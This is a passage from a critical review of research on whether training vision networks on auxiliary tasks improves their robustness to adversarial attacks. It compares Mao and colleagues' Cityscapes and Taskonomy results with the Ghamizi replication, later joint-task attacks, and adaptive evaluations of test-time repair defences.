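| One step | 26.35 | 26.28 | 26.79 | 26.71 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 13.04 | 13.64 | 14.76 | 14.48 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 10.15 | 10.51 | 11.22 | 11.52 |
| Houdini, 100 steps | 5.04 | 5.14 | 6.24 | 6.21 |

Houdini (Cissé, Adi and colleagues, 2017) is an attack tailored to the metric used to score a task. This helps here because mIoU has no usable gradient, so ordinary PGD has to attack a substitute loss. The score under Houdini was half the score under 100-step PGD.

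Adding the auto-encoder raised the score under 100-step PGD from 10.15 to 11.22, a gain of 1.07 points, but it also raised the score on unaltered images by 1.03 points. With or without the auto-encoder, the attack lowered the score by about 38.4 points. The result may therefore reflect only a slight overall improvement in segmentation. The network with both auxiliary tasks is stronger evidence that auxiliary tasks improve robustness, since it gained 1.37 points under attack while scoring slightly lower on unaltered images.

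For depth estimation, adding segmentation reduced the error under 100-step PGD by about 10%, from 10.8 to 9.69, and barely changed the error on unaltered images (1.799 and 1.792). This benefit is clearer than the one for segmentation, but the attack still increased the error more than fivefold.

Mao and colleagues report one result per network and no range across repeated training runs, so how much of a one-point difference is due to chance is hard to tell. The multitask networks did better under every attack with ten or more steps, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but these attacks all tested the same few networks.

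Stronger attacks might also reduce the remaining scores to zero. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, ran ten attacks on each image and kept the most damaging result. With a budget of 8/255, ordinarily trained Cityscapes networks fell to 0.00 mIoU. Their budget was twice as large and their networks were different, so this doesn't prove that the multitask networks would also fall to zero. Halmosi and colleagues called multitask training a promising defence, but were unsure how many tasks it needs and whether it carries over to other tasks and datasets.

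### The 110 pairs of tasks

The largest experiment used 11 Taskonomy tasks. Mao and colleagues trained one network for each task alone and one for each of the 110 pairs of a main task and an auxiliary task. They used a reduced dataset of 9,464 images from 1,500 rooms, with 80% of the rooms for training and the rest for testing. They attacked the main task using 50-step PGD with a budget of 4/255.

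They report that the auxiliary task improved performance under attack in 90 of the 110 pairs, with an average improvement of 10.23% over all 110. On unaltered images, it improved performance in 70 pairs, with an average improvement of 4.7% over all 110. Their published percentages for the attacked networks contain 88 gains rather than 90, but two of the 22 losses are below 0.2%, so the difference is unimportant.

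The effect varied a great deal between pairs:

| Main task | Auxiliary task | Change under attack |
|---|---|---:|
| Depth | Segmentation | +59.0% |
| Depth | Auto-encoder | +56.7% |
| Segmentation | Depth | +44.6% |
| 3D keypoints | Segmentation | +37.7% |
| 3D keypoints | 3D edges | −7.5% |
| Depth | Reshading | −8.0% |
| Euclidean depth | Reshading | −17.1% |

Keypoints are distinctive points in an image, and reshading means predicting how the scene would look when lit from the camera. Euclidean depth is the straight-line distance from the camera, while the other depth task measures distance along the direction the camera faces. Segmentation improved with all ten auxiliary tasks. When the auto-encoder was the main task, it got worse with seven of the ten, though it was among the most useful auxiliary tasks for depth.

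A few large gains pull the average up. The median change is about 7.6%, and without the two depth tasks the average falls to 7.4%. For Euclidean depth, the single-task network's listed error is 0.00485 under attack and 0.00637 on unaltered images, although an attack should increase the error. A misprinted unit would explain this and leave the percentages correct.

Training a depth estimation network to predict surface curvature as well reduced its depth error under attack by 56%, from 0.115 to 0.050, but raised its error on unaltered images from 0.029 to 0.047. The attack hardly affected this network because it was already bad at estimating depth. Segmentation was a much better second task, since adding it reduced both errors.

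The selection procedure also gave the pairs an advantage over the single-task baselines. For each pair, Mao and colleagues tried auxiliary weights of 0.1 and 0.01 and kept the one that gave the better result under attack. They describe no separate set of images for this choice, so they may have made it on the test images. Picking the better of two networks favours the pairs even if the auxiliary task does nothing. This bias probably can't account for a gain of 59%, but it could account for some of the many small gains.

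### Adding adversarial training

Mao and colleagues also combined multitask learning with adversarial training on Cityscapes. The budget was again 4/255.

| Attack on segmentation (mIoU) | Segmentation only | With depth | With auto-encoder | With both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 41.95 | 43.27 | 43.65 | 43.26 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 19.63 | 21.96 | 20.31 | 21.83 |
| Houdini, 100 steps | 17.05 | 19.45 | 17.36 | 19.16 |

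Under the Houdini attack, adversarial training alone raised the segmentation score from 5.04 to 17.05, and adding depth estimation raised it by another 2.40 points, a fifth as much. Adversarial training lowered the segmentation score on unaltered images by 6.63 points, of which adding depth estimation recovered 1.32. For depth estimation, adversarial training alone cut the error under 100-step PGD from 10.8 to 2.85, and adding segmentation cut it to 2.61.

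Multitask learning therefore helps modestly when added to adversarial training but is a poor replacement for it. Which auxiliary task helps seems to depend on the training method. For segmentation, the auto-encoder gave most of the benefit under ordinary training and depth estimation gave almost none. Under adversarial training, depth estimation gave most of the benefit and the auto-encoder gave almost none.

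In this comparison, the single-task network got one attack and one weight update for each batch of images. According to the algorithm in the supplement, the multitask network got two of each, one for segmentation alone and one for all its tasks together. Mao and colleagues present the greater variety of attacked images as part of the method, but without a single-task network that also gets two updates per batch, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the extra task from that of the extra training.

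The baseline may also have been weak, because the supplement gives a weight decay of 0.0001 for the Cityscapes networks, the value that did worst in Pang and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10. Segmentation networks may respond differently, but a gain of 2.40 points is small enough that weight decay could matter.

### Are networks trained on too few tasks?

Mao and colleagues conclude that deep networks are vulnerable "partly because they are trained on too few tasks". This is a claim about training, so the theorem and the pixel experiment offer little support for it. Both show that an attacker with more targets does less damage to each, which would be true even if learning extra tasks had no effect on the network. The relevant evidence comes from the single-task attacks on Cityscapes and Taskonomy, which suggest that training on an extra task often helps.

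The evidence about the number of tasks is less convincing. The 110 pairs only compare one task with two. The few three-task networks trained on Cityscapes gave mixed results. A third task raised the segmentation score under 100-step PGD from 11.22 to 11.52, but made no real difference under Houdini. For depth, the three-task network had an error of 10.41, worse than the 9.69 with segmentation as the only other task. With adversarial training, two tasks also did slightly better than three. If too few tasks were a major cause of fragility, one would expect steadier gains as the number rose.

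The choice of tasks seems to matter more than the number. Both pairs had two tasks, but segmentation greatly helped depth estimation while reshading harmed it. An auxiliary task may also help by supplying extra labels or by making the network better at its main task. Extra labels cannot be the whole explanation, because the auto-encoder needs none.

In *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021) proposed a defence that adjusts each incoming image to restore its performance on a second task before classifying it. They argued that an attacker who knows about the defence must satisfy two objectives at once, and cited the 2020 paper to explain why this is harder. *Robust Machine Learning by Integrating Context*, Mao's 2023 doctoral thesis, again lists learning several tasks together among the ways to make networks more robust.

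## Later tests of the multitask claim

In October 2021, Ghamizi and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg repeated the 2020 study on a larger scale. They evaluated 935 multitask networks built from the same 11 Taskonomy tasks, and varied the norm, perturbation budget, encoder and training length. They found that extra tasks do not reliably make a network more robust and sometimes make it less so. Their standard attack was PGD with 25 steps and an L∞ budget of 8/255, twice the budget in the original experiment on 110 pairs.

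### Norms, budgets and encoders

Ghamizi and colleagues tested attacks under both the L2 norm, used in the original theorem, and the L∞ norm, used in the original experiments, with ε set to 8/255 for each. They confirmed the earlier finding under L2 attacks, but extra tasks did not reliably help under L∞ attacks, whether the attacker targeted one task or all of them.

This contrast may have more to do with the size of the perturbation than with the norm. An L2 budget of 8/255 limits the length of the whole perturbation, so changing a single value by 8/255 uses it up. On a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, the longest perturbation allowed under the L∞ budget is about 443 times (√196,608) as long as the longest allowed under the L2 budget. The theorem assumes a tiny perturbation, so it should hold best under the much weaker L2 attack.

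The results for different L∞ budgets fit this explanation. Ghamizi and colleagues tested budgets of 4/255, 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, and described multitask learning as unreliable above 4/255. Their replication suggests that the benefit fades at larger budgets. It doesn't show that the original measurements were wrong, since Mao and colleagues used 4/255 for their single-task attacks.

The results for larger encoders fit the original claim less well. Ghamizi and colleagues trained networks on pairs of tasks, using three families of encoder. With ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, 80% of the multitask networks were more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts to attacks on one task. The original Taskonomy experiments all used the much smaller ResNet-18.

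### Counting the pairs

The main tables in the replication cover five tasks, which make 20 pairs of a main task and an auxiliary task. The tasks are segmentation, the two kinds of depth estimation, surface normals (the direction each surface faces) and edge occlusion, which appeared above as 3D edges. Ghamizi and colleagues score each network by its relative task vulnerability:

v = (error under attack − error on the unaltered image) / error on the unaltered image

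They average this over the test images. A score of 5 means the attack adds five times the original error, and a lower score counts as greater robustness.

The table below counts how many of the four possible auxiliary tasks gave a better result than training on the main task alone. For Mao and colleagues, "better" means a lower error or a higher segmentation score under attack. For Ghamizi and colleagues, it means lower relative vulnerability in networks that weight both tasks equally. The last column covers an attack that Ghamizi and colleagues designed for multitask networks, which rebalances the tasks' gradients as it runs so that no task is neglected.

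| Main task | Mao and colleagues, PGD | Ghamizi and colleagues, PGD | Same, Auto-PGD | Same, rebalancing attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Segmentation | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Depth | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Euclidean depth | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Surface normals | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Edge occlusion | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Total out of 20 | 16 | 11 | 9 | 11 |

Adding a task helped about half the time in the replication, far less often than 16 out of 20. Still, some of what Ghamizi and colleagues write is more negative than their results support. They state that under L∞ attacks no single-task network was more vulnerable than the multitask networks with the same main task. In their own PGD results, however, the single-task network for surface normals was more vulnerable (10.82) than all four multitask pairs (7.43 to 9.48).

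They also overstate the benefit of multitask learning when they write that, for every single-task network, at least one multitask network with the same main task is less vulnerable under the stronger attacks. Edge occlusion is a clear exception. Under Auto-PGD, the single-task network had a vulnerability score of 81.77, while the four pairs with equal weights scored between 135.4 and 171.8. Under ordinary PGD, the same four pairs had all scored better than the single-task network.

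Some of the differences behind these counts are too small to mean much. For segmentation under Auto-PGD, the only win is 0.88 against 0.89. The tables also list the single-task networks twice, once beside the pairs with equal weights and once beside those with tuned weights. A single-task network has no task weights to tune, yet the edge-occlusion network scored 81.77 in one place and 68.06 in the other. Differences of a sixth can apparently arise by chance, although the gap between 81.77 and 135.4 is much larger.

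### Problems with a relative measure

Relative vulnerability can rate one network as more vulnerable than another even when it makes fewer errors both before and after an attack. If an attack raises one network's error from 10 to 60, the score is 5. If it raises another's from 8 to 56, the score is 6. Since an auxiliary task often improves performance on unaltered images, this measure can penalise a multitask network for that improvement.

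Segmentation has a further problem because its error, one minus the intersection over union, cannot exceed 1. A network with an error of 0.52 on unaltered images can score at most 0.92, while a better one with an error of 0.48 can score up to 1.08. An attack that ruined both segmentations would therefore give the better network the worse score. All five segmentation networks with equal weights scored between 0.88 and 0.92 under Auto-PGD, as they might if little of the segmentation survived in any of them. This may partly explain the sharpest disagreement in the table, where all four auxiliary tasks helped segmentation in the original study but none did under PGD in the replication.

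In their preprint, Ghamizi and colleagues say they chose the measure because success rates are hard to define for tasks such as depth estimation. They report results in each task's own metric in an appendix. The measure is reasonable for comparing tasks with different units, but the error under attack is more informative for deciding whether a second task makes a network safer.

The two studies also weighted the tasks differently. Mao and colleagues gave auxiliary tasks a weight of 0.1 or 0.01, so the main task dominated, while the basic comparison in the replication weights both tasks equally. Because the budget, weights and measure all differ, the replication is a poor check on the original numbers. It is a test of whether the claim holds generally, which is how Ghamizi and colleagues present it.

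A more direct test would be to run newer attacks on the original networks. Mao and colleagues released trained Cityscapes networks for segmentation and depth, and a demonstration network for Taskonomy segmentation. They marked the other Taskonomy networks as coming soon. Ghamizi and colleagues trained their own networks instead. They left out Cityscapes, and so did not test the original results on it. Their preprint argues that such segmentation datasets have less variety and are weak even against single-task attacks.

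### Vulnerable tasks or more tasks?

Ghamizi and colleagues propose that what matters is how vulnerable the added task is, and that the number of tasks does not matter. They define a task's marginal vulnerability as the change in the attacker's achievable loss when the attacker adds that task to the list of targets. For equal weights, they derive the bound

change ≤ ε · ( E‖g_new‖ + max E‖gᵢ‖ )

where g_new is the gradient of the added task and the maximum runs over the tasks already under attack. The number of tasks does not appear in it.

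A bound of this kind is weak evidence because it only limits how much the vulnerability can rise. In the earlier example with gradients (4, 3) and (4, −3), adding the second task lowers the vulnerability from 5ε to 4ε, while the bound allows an increase of up to 10ε. The bound is correct, but the number of tasks could still matter a great deal.

The experiment by Ghamizi and colleagues is more persuasive. They trained a network on five tasks and attacked growing combinations of them. Vulnerability often rose as they added tasks to the attack, mostly when they added segmentation. This contradicts the simple prediction that each added task makes a joint attack harder, and is expected when one task has much larger gradients than the others. But they attacked the same network throughout, so the experiment has the same limitation as the original one on random subsets of pixels.

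For single-task attacks, their own tables fit the theory badly. Segmentation added the most vulnerability in joint attacks, so the theory suggests avoiding it as an auxiliary task. Yet under single-task PGD with equal weights, it was the most helpful of the four auxiliary tasks for Euclidean depth, surface normals and edge occlusion. It also gave depth estimation its largest gain in the original study. The choice of task mattered in both studies, but a task's vulnerability in joint attacks does not seem to predict well how much it helps as an auxiliary task.

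Ghamizi and colleagues also looked for less computationally demanding ways to choose an auxiliary task. Relative vulnerability correlated strongly between ResNet18 and ResNet50 encoders (0.94), and performance on unaltered images correlated even more strongly with robustness (0.98). Stopping training after 50 of 150 passes through the data gave a correlation of only 0.55. The p-values they report fit samples of 25 networks, which suggests they pooled all five main tasks. Edge occlusion scores far higher than segmentation whatever the auxiliary task, so a pooled correlation can be close to 1 even if the shortcut is poor at choosing an auxiliary task for a given main task.

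### Tuned weights and stronger attacks

Equal weights let tasks with large losses dominate training, so Ghamizi and colleagues also tested weights that the Taskonomy researchers had found to work well on unaltered images. These weights greatly reduced vulnerability to PGD attacks. With depth as the main task and segmentation as the auxiliary one, relative vulnerability fell from 5.74 to 1.25. All 20 task pairs were less vulnerable than both their equal-weight versions and the single-task network.

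The improvement from tuning the task weights disappeared under stronger attacks. For depth with segmentation, the score under Auto-PGD was 17.17 with equal weights and 18.27 with tuned ones. Tuned weights gave a lower score in 11 of the 20 task pairs under Auto-PGD and in 6 under the rebalancing attack. Ghamizi and colleagues attribute the earlier gains to gradient masking.

Rebalancing is probably not the main reason their own attack did so well. A single-task network has nothing to rebalance, but the attack still raised the depth-only network's score from 5.61 under PGD to 13.57. The simplest conclusion is that the 25-step PGD attack was too weak, which also casts doubt on the results based on it, including those unfavourable to multitask learning.

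The same doubt applies to the original Taskonomy results, because those networks also had unequal weights and faced only PGD. Mao and colleagues used 50 steps and observed that more steps made little difference, but this can also happen when an attack is stuck. The Cityscapes results are better supported because, besides PGD and Houdini, they include a 100-step attack with momentum, which helps an attack keep moving when it would otherwise get stuck. Under the momentum attack, adding segmentation still reduced the depth error from 12.04 to 10.72.

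Joint attacks have also improved. The usual method raises the sum of the tasks' losses. In *Attacking All Tasks at Once Using Adversarial Examples in Multi-Task Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that the task with the largest gradients then dominates the attack. On a dataset of indoor scenes with three tasks, attacking the sum had much the same effect as attacking segmentation alone. Ghamizi and colleagues' replication shows a similar pattern. When they attacked segmentation and depth together instead of one at a time, the segmentation score changed only from 0.86 to 0.85, while the depth score fell from 5.74 to 1.99. Some of the robustness that Mao and colleagues measured under joint attacks may therefore reflect a badly balanced attack.

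Zhang and colleagues designed an attack that balances the tasks. It was the most effective method on 7 of 8 networks for one dataset and 6 of 8 for another. On networks without adversarial training, it was up to 80% more effective than the alternatives. They also found that networks that share more of their parameters between tasks tend to be more vulnerable, because an attack on one task carries over more easily to related ones. Adversarial training helped far more than any arrangement of tasks, cutting the loss of performance under attack from 47–106% to 6–29%.

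A shared encoder can even expose tasks to an attacker who cannot access them. In *Adversarial Attacks on Hidden Tasks in Multi-Task Learning*, Zhe, Nagaike and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who knows the encoder and some of the tasks but has no access to the target task and no labelled data for it. This is realistic when developers build on a public encoder without changing it. On photographs of faces and clothing, their attack reduced accuracy on the hidden task by at least 20% more than existing attacks that also lacked access to it. It had little effect on the visible tasks, so an operator who monitored only those might not notice the attack.

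### Repairing images with a second task

In 2021, Mao and colleagues moved the auxiliary task from training to deployment. Their defence relies on a self-supervised task, which needs no human labels. A small additional network learns to recognise that two cropped or recoloured versions of one image belong together and that versions of different images do not. Attacks on the classifier also tend to damage performance on this task, although the attacker never aims at it. The defence works in three steps:

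1. It measures the self-supervised loss on the incoming image.
2. It runs 40 steps of PGD in reverse, changing the pixels to lower that loss, with a budget twice the attacker's.
3. It passes the repaired image to the ordinary classifier.

Mao and colleagues added this repair to existing adversarially trained classifiers. On CIFAR-10, it raised the best classifier's robust accuracy from 60.90% to 63.83% under the Carlini–Wagner attack and from 60.22% to 67.79% under AutoAttack.

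They also considered an attacker who knows about the repair and tries to fool the classifier while keeping the self-supervised loss low, so that the defence has nothing to fix. As the attacker put more weight on keeping that loss low, the benefit of the repair vanished, but the attack on the classifier also grew weaker. Mao and colleagues concluded that the attacker's best strategy is to ignore the defence, and assumed this in their remaining tests.

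The conclusion was wrong because an attacker has a third option, which is to search for an image that the classifier still gets wrong after the repair. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) did this in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. They attacked the repair and the classifier as one system, using an approximate gradient for the repair and averaging over its randomness. Their attacker does not have to keep the self-supervised loss low, so it avoids the conflict between two objectives on which Mao and colleagues had relied.

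| CIFAR-10 test in Croce and colleagues | Robust accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Classifier without repair | 59.4% |
| With repair, AutoAttack images made for the classifier alone | 67.0% |
| With repair, Auto-PGD images made for the classifier alone | 63.9% |
| With repair, Auto-PGD on the whole system | 58.4% |

The first two results with repair almost match the figures that Mao and colleagues reported, so the reproduction was faithful. Croce and colleagues also explain that AutoAttack looked so weak because it returns the original image when it fails to fool the classifier. Most of the images in that test were therefore unaltered, and the defence got credit for classifying them correctly.

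Croce and colleagues processed images in batches of 50 instead of 512 to fit the test on one graphics processor, and they acknowledge that this may have hurt the defence. The deficit was also only one point, so the repair may do no harm. But it brought no measurable benefit and took 407 times as much computing time as the classifier alone.

Eight other defences that adapt at test time also did worse than their developers had reported. One of them, from 2020, also repairs images with a self-supervised task, and its robust accuracy fell from 51.02% to 3.7%.

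### How later work uses the idea

Later papers disagree about whether the 2020 claim held up. Zhang and colleagues write that the replication by Ghamizi and colleagues overturned it, but Ghamizi and colleagues say their study "does not entirely reject" the benefits of auxiliary tasks. Others treat the benefit as established. Das and Chau (2022), in *Hear No Evil*, cite the success of multitask learning in computer vision as a reason to try it in speech recognition, with accent classification among the added tasks. In 2026, *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* still described the positive effects of multitask learning on robustness as "quite well-explored". Mao's 2023 thesis, which came after the replication, also lists multitask learning as a defence.

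Much of the later work combines several tasks with adversarial training instead of relying on the tasks alone. *Adversarially Robust Multi-task Representation Learning* gives theoretical bounds for a network that learns a shared representation from several tasks and then has to perform a new one under attack. The earlier tasks are meant to help with the new one, which is a different benefit from the one in the 2020 paper.

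Ghamizi later developed a defence that uses auxiliary tasks. *GAT* (2023) adds them to adversarial training and looks for a balance in which no task can improve without another getting worse. On CIFAR-10, it reached 56.21% robust accuracy with a ResNet-50 and outperformed eight other forms of adversarial training. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, it raised the AUC under attack from 50%, no better than guessing, to 83%.
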